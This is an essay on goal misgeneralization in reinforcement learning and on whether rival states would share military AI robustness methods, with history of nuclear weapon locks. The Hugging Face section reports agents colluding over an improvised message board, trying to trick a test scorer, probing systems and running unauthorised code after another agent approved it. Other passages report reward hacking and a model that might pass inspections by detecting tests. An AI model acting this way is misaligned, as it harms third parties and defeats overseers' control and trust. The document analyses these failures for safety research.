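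A signal is more useful if faking it would put the sender at a disadvantage. For example, a rival that withdraws its missile launchers weakens any attack it was planning. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival is sincere, and that a sincere rival would withdraw 50% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. A withdrawal would then raise the chance of sincerity to 81%. But if the rival could use decoys to fake the withdrawal, and an insincere rival did so 30% of the time, the chance would be only 42%. Sensors that can recognise decoys therefore make a genuine withdrawal easier to believe, while general suspicion of everything an enemy does makes it harder.

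## The CoinRun agent that learned the wrong goal

Nobody yet knows why language models escalate in simulated crises. They may lack some skill, or their training may have taught them an unintended goal. Researchers have produced the second kind of failure in simple video games, where the cause is much easier to see. They call it goal misgeneralization, which means that a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. An enemy can exploit some of these goals, but others do harm only after the enemy has gone.

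### A coin that was always in the same place

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents (programs that learn by acting) can handle levels they have not seen before. A computer can generate any number of different levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

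In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more of a numerical reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and it learned to finish the levels reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

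The reward was correct throughout. But in training, the coin was always beside the wall at the end of the level, so an agent that ran to the right earned the same reward as one that sought the coin. In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, and it ran on through in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced two different wrong goals in one program, running right and reaching the wall.

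A simple success rate can make this kind of error look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed because it had been bumping into coins on its way to the end.

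A small change in training greatly reduced the error. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in about 2% of the 100,000 training levels, the agent ran past it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent then learned to find it anywhere. A similar agent, which had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, was harder to correct. It kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position over a fairly large area.

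These remedies were easy to apply because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. CoinRun's designers built the game to test generalisation and gave it endlessly varied obstacles, but they still left the coin in one place.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system in a new setting is still capable of the intended task but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Capable means that a little extra training or a better prompt would get the system to perform the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to store a goal internally.

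The definition also excludes specification gaming, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization. As an example of a faulty reward, it cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

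Brittle systems lose their skill when conditions change. One agent that Shah and colleagues studied could either fail this way or keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal, depending on the test. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it could often follow a guide that knew the order.

| Test | What the agent did | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good guide | Followed it and remembered the order | High |
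| Picture turned upside down | Got stuck near the top of the map | About zero |
| Guide that visits the spheres in the wrong order | Followed it closely | Far worse than moving at random |

The agent could observe its own penalties, so it had enough information to work out that the guide was wrong. It followed the guide anyway, steering skilfully round obstacles and losing points at each stop.

This difference matters for military robustness because making a drone with the wrong goal more robust in the ordinary sense makes it more dangerous to its owner and to anyone near its actual destination. A brittle drone that flies into fog may crash in a field, but a drone with the wrong goal and good protection against fog and jamming will fly to the wrong place.

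### Wrong goals that an enemy can bait

A drone might be trained to attack radar vehicles in scenarios where the radar always stands beside a generator. A drone that flies to the generator would then score just as well as one that flies to the radar. If the drone learns to fly to generators, an enemy who discovers this can lure it to an empty field by putting a generator there. This would work even if the drone's software could distinguish a radar from a generator perfectly, so better recognition would not solve the problem, as it might with an ordinary decoy.

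In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials in which the red line was not on the way to it. If the designers had wanted lines, anyone with a yellow gem could have led the agent away from them. A drone that preferred generators as strongly would waste 89 out of 100 attacks.

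An enemy might find such an error more easily than ordinary brittleness. It wouldn't need a copy of the model, because it could look at what the drones had hit. Brittle drones miss in many directions, but these would repeatedly hit generators and leave the radars next to them intact. The drones' owner could see the same pattern and would have a strong reason to retrain them, because fixing the error would directly increase combat power.

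The sphere agent's behaviour suggests another way an enemy could exploit a wrongly learned goal. If robotic lorries learned to follow the vehicle in front instead of driving to their destination, an enemy could imitate the leading vehicle and capture them. This could do more harm than jamming the convoy, which might only stop the lorries.

### Wrong goals that appear after the fighting

Shah and colleagues also built a game in which monsters chase an agent around a grid. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, which destroys the monster. A sensible player collects shields while there are monsters and apples afterwards.

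The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 moves, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 moves. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 moves, which included some time without monsters, correctly switched to apples.

An air-defence system trained in simulated wars could make the same error. When nearly every approaching aircraft is hostile, "protect the base" and "shoot down whatever approaches" earn almost the same reward. After a ceasefire, airliners return, and a system that had learned the second goal would fire on them. No enemy would have exposed the mistake during the war, and a system that fired at everything that approached might even have won more engagements than one with the right goal. Shah and colleagues include the absence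 of a major world war among the conditions that usually stay fixed during training. Military simulations may instead lack peacetime conditions, because they nearly always include an enemy.

Greater skill can also reveal a wrong goal. In another of their games, an agent scored a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, cutting faster always raised its score. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and then scored almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut more slowly. In a version where no trees grew back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

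If a planning tool learned from slow campaigns that more strikes are always better, it could make a comparable mistake once it was able to plan thousands of them. It might recommend destroying bridges and power stations that its own side would need after winning. The enemy would have no reason to provoke these strikes, because it would suffer from them too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant them to work separately inside a closed environment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work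 out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. It also reports that the agents had misunderstood the scorer and that the effort did not improve their scores. The motives are less certain than the scale of the attack, since METR's team relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records.

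The incident is related to goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skill and applied it to something nobody had asked for. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to collaborate. But part of the incident was specification gaming, because the feedback in training was not always correct. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that were rewarded for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, and that did so more often as training continued. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both problems at once, and that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

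No opponent caused the attack, but an opponent could exploit one of the weaknesses behind it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted an approval. A hostile agent could post the same message. OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, though it gave no results when it announced them. If the training works, it will protect against both enemies and a repeat of July, the kind of double benefit that the argument about enemies predicts.

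### What adversarial training and red teams can find

Adversarial training, which teaches image classifiers with attacked pictures, has a counterpart for agents that searches for difficult situations instead of altered pixels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether it also corrects wrong goals. The method uses regret, the gap between the best score that any agent could get in a situation and the score that this agent gets:

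1. The agent plays levels of a game.
2. A second program looks for levels in which the agent's regret is large.
3. The agent trains on those levels.
4. The second program searches again, because the agent has changed.

Ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place because it rewards a good average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, 1% of an air-defence system's training scenarios take place after a ceasefire, and training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. Ignoring ceasefires lowers the system's average by at most 0.01, so training can stop without correcting the fault. If the second program found the ceasefire scenarios, it would use them repeatedly, and the system could lose up to 1 in each.

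Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way can't have a seriously wrong goal in any situation the search covers. In their experiments, agents trained on random levels learned wrong goals. Agents trained with regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced of these methods worked best. Earlier researchers had promoted these methods mainly for making agents learn faster and perform more robustly. Some work on robustness therefore also helps agents learn the right goals.

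A wartime enemy searches in a similar way, but only among situations it can create and gain from, so it will find the generator in the field but not the airliner after the ceasefire. Developers can simulate both, but a military that funds the search only to win battles will probably simulate mostly battles, and the proof doesn't cover situations outside the set.

The method also needs a reliable reward in the situations that separate the right goal from the wrong one. In a maze, the reward is reliable because the program tracks where the cheese is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent is trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict what the human engineer would say. The two goals differ only where the engineer is mistaken, so the engineer can't correct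 the agent in those cases. Similarly, target-recognition software could learn to report what an analyst would see. A decoy that fooled analysts would then fool the software too, even if the sensor data were good enough to expose it.

Red teams have the same difficulty, as well as the general problem that a failed attack proves little. DARPA's SABER programme will judge its attacks on a ground vehicle by how much they slow it down, so a vehicle that drove at full speed to the wrong place would score well. For language models, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a standard test of prompt injection measures something narrower than whether an agent is pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Even an error that people see can go unrecognised. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in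 early July did not know what it meant.

Reading a model's reasoning may help testers notice errors they weren't looking for. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was option A. The training answers were all true, but the model learned to choose by position. Its written reasoning could support the correct answer while it selected a different one. An officer with time to compare a recommendation with the reasoning behind it could catch that kind of mismatch.

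Shah and colleagues also suggest building several models that all do well in training and asking a person to decide when the models disagree. Testers wouldn't have to guess in advance which feature matters, although such a system might ask for help too often. The approach also depends on the models learning different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents several times from different random starting points, and the wrong goals appeared consistently. Several CoinRun agents would probably all have run past the coin, so the system wouldn't have asked a person to decide.

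## Nuclear weapon locks and whether rivals would share robustness methods

An air-defence system that had learned to shoot at everything would threaten a former enemy's airliners after a ceasefire, so the former enemy would have a reason to help fix it. In the best-known case of such help, the United States explained the basic design of the permissive action link (PAL) to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A PAL is a coded lock that stops people without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. States might share some AI safety methods for the same reason, but probably not methods that make a weapon harder to deceive.

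### Why the United States built the locks

Around 1960, American inspectors visited European bases where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. At one base, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

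President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies, and American laboratories hurried to develop a lock. An early type was a switch inside the weapon that opened with a four-digit code. Later types used codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks because commanders could then spread weapons over many sites in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, and still control their use. But adoption was slow. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons had no locks, and fitting the rest took two more years.

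### What the Soviet Union learned

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the United States could share the basic designs of its nuclear weapon locks. Both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

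The United States could explain how its locks worked while keeping its codes and the rest of the weapon secret. Somebody who knows how a four-digit lock works still has 10,000 codes to try. A thief could wire around the earliest locks, but only after getting hold of a weapon. Designers later buried the locks inside the weapon and added a skin that ruined the weapon if anyone broke through. Those versions would have been much harder to explain without describing the weapon.

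A lock on a Soviet nuclear weapon could stop a thief or a rogue officer from using it, but not a launch that Moscow had ordered. Such locks therefore made Americans safer without making Soviet forces better at fighting a war, and the Soviet Union could accept them without becoming easier to defeat.

Accounts differ on what made the exchange possible. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) emphasises earlier contact between American and Soviet experts, and argues that the lack of such contact later hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues describe what Soviet engineers did with the information, so it's hard to judge how much safer the information made Soviet weapons.

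### Why China did not get the same help

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that China asked for help with nuclear weapon locks in 1982. Agnew, a retired director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

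Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to revive the idea. In 1994, he and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on strict procedures for safety. They suspected that Russia might already have helped with locks. When Hecker visited China that October, his hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety. But the State Department limited cooperation to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and most of Washington worried about Chinese spying. In 1999, a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs, and the programme collapsed.

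RAND's explanation therefore fits 1982 better than the 1990s. When Agnew delivered the request, American contact with China's weapons scientists had barely begun. By 1994, the two sides had been visiting each other for more than a decade, and suspicion was the larger obstacle. Hecker helped create the programme, so he may be inclined to see its end as a missed opportunity.

His account also shows why it is hard to help a rival with safety alone. In October 1994, the Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, China carried out a test that demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, according to a recent history by Hui Zhang. A test in 1996 demonstrated a safer explosive, so the scientists' explanation was at least partly true.

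Competition between the United States and China has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security again. In response, NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, held unofficial talks with Chinese experts near Beijing in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

### Who gains from sharing

Unlike a nuclear weapon lock, a method for recognising decoys makes its owner better at fighting. If a state's target recognition can resist a rival's decoys, the rival's defence becomes less effective. Sharing the method with that rival would make the state's own decoys less effective too.

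Suppose countries X and Y would each fire 100 missiles in a war. With ordinary software, 50 of each side's missiles would hit real targets and 50 would hit decoys. X has a method that raises the number hitting real targets to 70. If each side's payoff is its own hits on real targets minus its rival's, X leads by 20 if it keeps the method secret, and the two are level if X shares it.

X also has a method for preventing accidents. Each country's AI has a 2% chance per year of starting a war by mistake, and the method cuts this to 1%. Each country would lose 1,000 points in such a war. If both countries use the method instead of only X, the total risk falls from about 3% to about 2%, and each country's average loss falls from 30 points a year to 20.

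| Method | What X does | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising decoys | Keeps it secret | +20 | −20 |
| Recognising decoys | Shares it | 0 | 0 |
| Preventing accidents | Keeps it secret | −30 | −30 |
| Preventing accidents | Shares it | −20 | −20 |

Sharing the decoy method moves 20 points of advantage from X to Y. Sharing the accident method benefits each country by 10 points, so X would gain from sharing it even if Y gave nothing in return.

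Some methods would do both. Software that can tell an airliner from a bomber might prevent an accident in peacetime and find more bombers in wartime. If the two countries fought, X would lose 20 points by having shared such a method, but it would gain 10 from the lower risk of accidents. If X thinks there is only a 10% chance of a deliberate war that year, the expected loss is 2 points, which is less than the gain, so it should share. A military that plans as if war were certain would keep the method to itself. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* notes that militaries tend to judge each other by worst-case possibilities.

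Even the accident method may not deliver its full benefit. RAND warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could lead a rival to drive faster. If Y responded to the safer software by using twice as much of it, its risk would go back up from 1% to 2% and X would gain nothing. American officials similarly feared that with better locks, Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons closer to launch. CNAS (2021) also argues that robust and secure military AI could cause problems for international stability even when it works properly.

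### What researchers have proposed

In a 2019 policy brief for CSET, Imbrie and Kania evaluated AI safety and security measures that they thought could benefit rival powers. They worried that competition in AI was already causing friction and had created potential flashpoints. CSET's article on the same subject suggests that discussions of AI testing and evaluation could eventually extend to meetings between militaries. It also suggests adding AI safety to existing American talks with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability, since trust is likely to be scarce.

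Conversations about testing can be fairly safe for both sides. An air force can explain that it tests its software with unfamiliar camera angles without revealing which angles make it fail.

Hoffman (2021), in *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and recommends collaboration on adversarial robustness itself, though he doesn't specify which countries should take part. He is writing about cyber defence, where the case for sharing is better than for missiles because rival states also have common enemies, such as criminals. Hoffman also warns that AI could give states a reason to sabotage each other's systems, and that a victim might mistake spying for an attack. Systems that are harder to sabotage could make such crises rarer. But by sharing methods, each state would also help protect networks that its own hackers want to enter.

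Bucknall and colleagues ask how cooperation on technical AI safety could go wrong. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They compare four areas of work:

- **Verification**, or ways to check claims about an AI system, is one of the less risky areas. The parties can limit the checks to facts that they already know.
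- **Protocols**, such as common safety procedures and definitions of an incident, are also less risky because they mostly write down shared knowledge.
- **Infrastructure**, such as shared computers and software, is riskier because a rival could use it for other purposes or tamper with it.
- **Evaluations**, or joint tests of what AI systems can do, are also riskier. Tests for dangerous weapons knowledge, for example, can involve secret information.

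They compare only the risks of these areas and leave the benefits to later research. Robustness isn't a separate area on their list, but their questions apply to it easily. A method for recognising decoys would help a rival fight, and explaining it properly might reveal what the sharing country's sensors can detect. A common procedure for what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator would be much less risky to share.

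RAND is more cautious about technical work in general. It points out that research into how AI models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient models, which would help Chinese developers who lack advanced chips. It prefers cooperation on risk-management procedures and incident reporting, where the United States might also learn something. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

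### Methods that are already public

Much of the research on robustness is public, which limits what a state could share that its rival doesn't already have. Mądry and colleagues published their method for adversarial training in 2017, DARPA has released tools from its GARD programme, and Chinese military researchers publish their own work on adversarial examples. RAND argues that even a lead of a few months in AI could be valuable, but no state has such a lead in methods that are publicly available.

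Militaries can still keep their data and test results secret. A force needs pictures of a particular decoy to train software to recognise it, and realistic trials to check whether the training worked. A rival would probably learn more from those pictures and trial results than from another paper on training methods.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, wants research on robustness and predictability to stay open. In a white paper for the defence community, it predicts that militaries will be tempted to classify this work and race each other to build controllable systems. It argues that openness makes unexpected catastrophes less likely on all sides. In peacetime, for example, the United States would not want Russia to deploy autonomous weapons that react unpredictably to situations missing from their training data. This argument is strong for sharing ways to prevent accidents but weaker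 for sharing ways to resist deception, because in wartime each side wants its decoys to fool the other's weapons.

A paper that explains a defence helps every rival protect its systems, but people can also learn how to attack from a published test. RAND gives the example of a test that measures whether an AI system can help with hacking, which developers could also use to train the system to hack. Similarly, if a military published photographs of every camouflage pattern that fooled its detector, enemies could copy those patterns.

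But secrecy can hide a danger that both sides share. American weapon designers discovered from three-dimensional computer models that their earlier two-dimensional models had been dangerously misleading about accidental explosions. Designers in another country who relied on two-dimensional models could have been overconfident for the same reason. The United States had a reason to keep the new models secret, because they may also have been useful for designing weapons, but it could have shared the warning without them.

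The same compromise could work for AI. The experimental Air Force targeting program's confidence stayed high even when a new view of the missiles made it mostly wrong. The Air Force could publish the general lesson, that a new viewing angle can make a program's confidence meaningless, and keep secret the exact angles and sensors, which an enemy could use to exploit the weakness. Other countries could then check their own software, and an enemy would learn little.

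### Showing a rival what a model will do

A state that shares a safety method may want to know whether its rival uses it. This would be harder to verify for AI models than compliance was for missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. An AI model emits nothing comparable that would reveal whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

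Help Net Security suggests that states first agree on which model weights (the numbers a model has learned), code, training data and logs to share, with protections for privacy. States could also monitor how much computing power each country uses for military AI, since computing leaves a measurable footprint. Such monitoring might reveal a large secret project, but not how the finished model behaves.

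Sharing a model's weights is risky because a rival could then practise attacking a copy, as the adversary that beat KataGo did. An inspector with unlimited access to a targeting model could look for ways to defeat it as well as for accident risks.

Limiting the number of tests would help. Suppose inspectors bring 1,000 scenarios, run them on the model inside a sealed computer and learn only whether it passed each one. If it passes them all, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of scenarios of that kind. The adversary that beat KataGo trained on about a million games, so 1,000 pass-or-fail results would give an attacker much less information. The Open Skies Treaty used a similar compromise, allowing countries to fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

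Passing the test would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a warning system judged ten unclear signals a day and got 0.3% of them wrong, it would make about 11 mistakes a year. A model might pass only because it detected the test, much as some malicious software stays inactive while security researchers are observing it. The rival could also install a different model after the inspectors left.

Mathematical proof would be more convincing than a sample of tests, but Bucknall and colleagues consider existing proof methods inadequate for language models and complex autonomous agents. They also warn that a state helping to develop verification tools could hide a flaw in them and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

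Governments have found it easier to make promises about how they will use AI than to share safety methods. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either country to teach the other a safety method or open a model to inspection, but neither can easily check whether the other is keeping its word.
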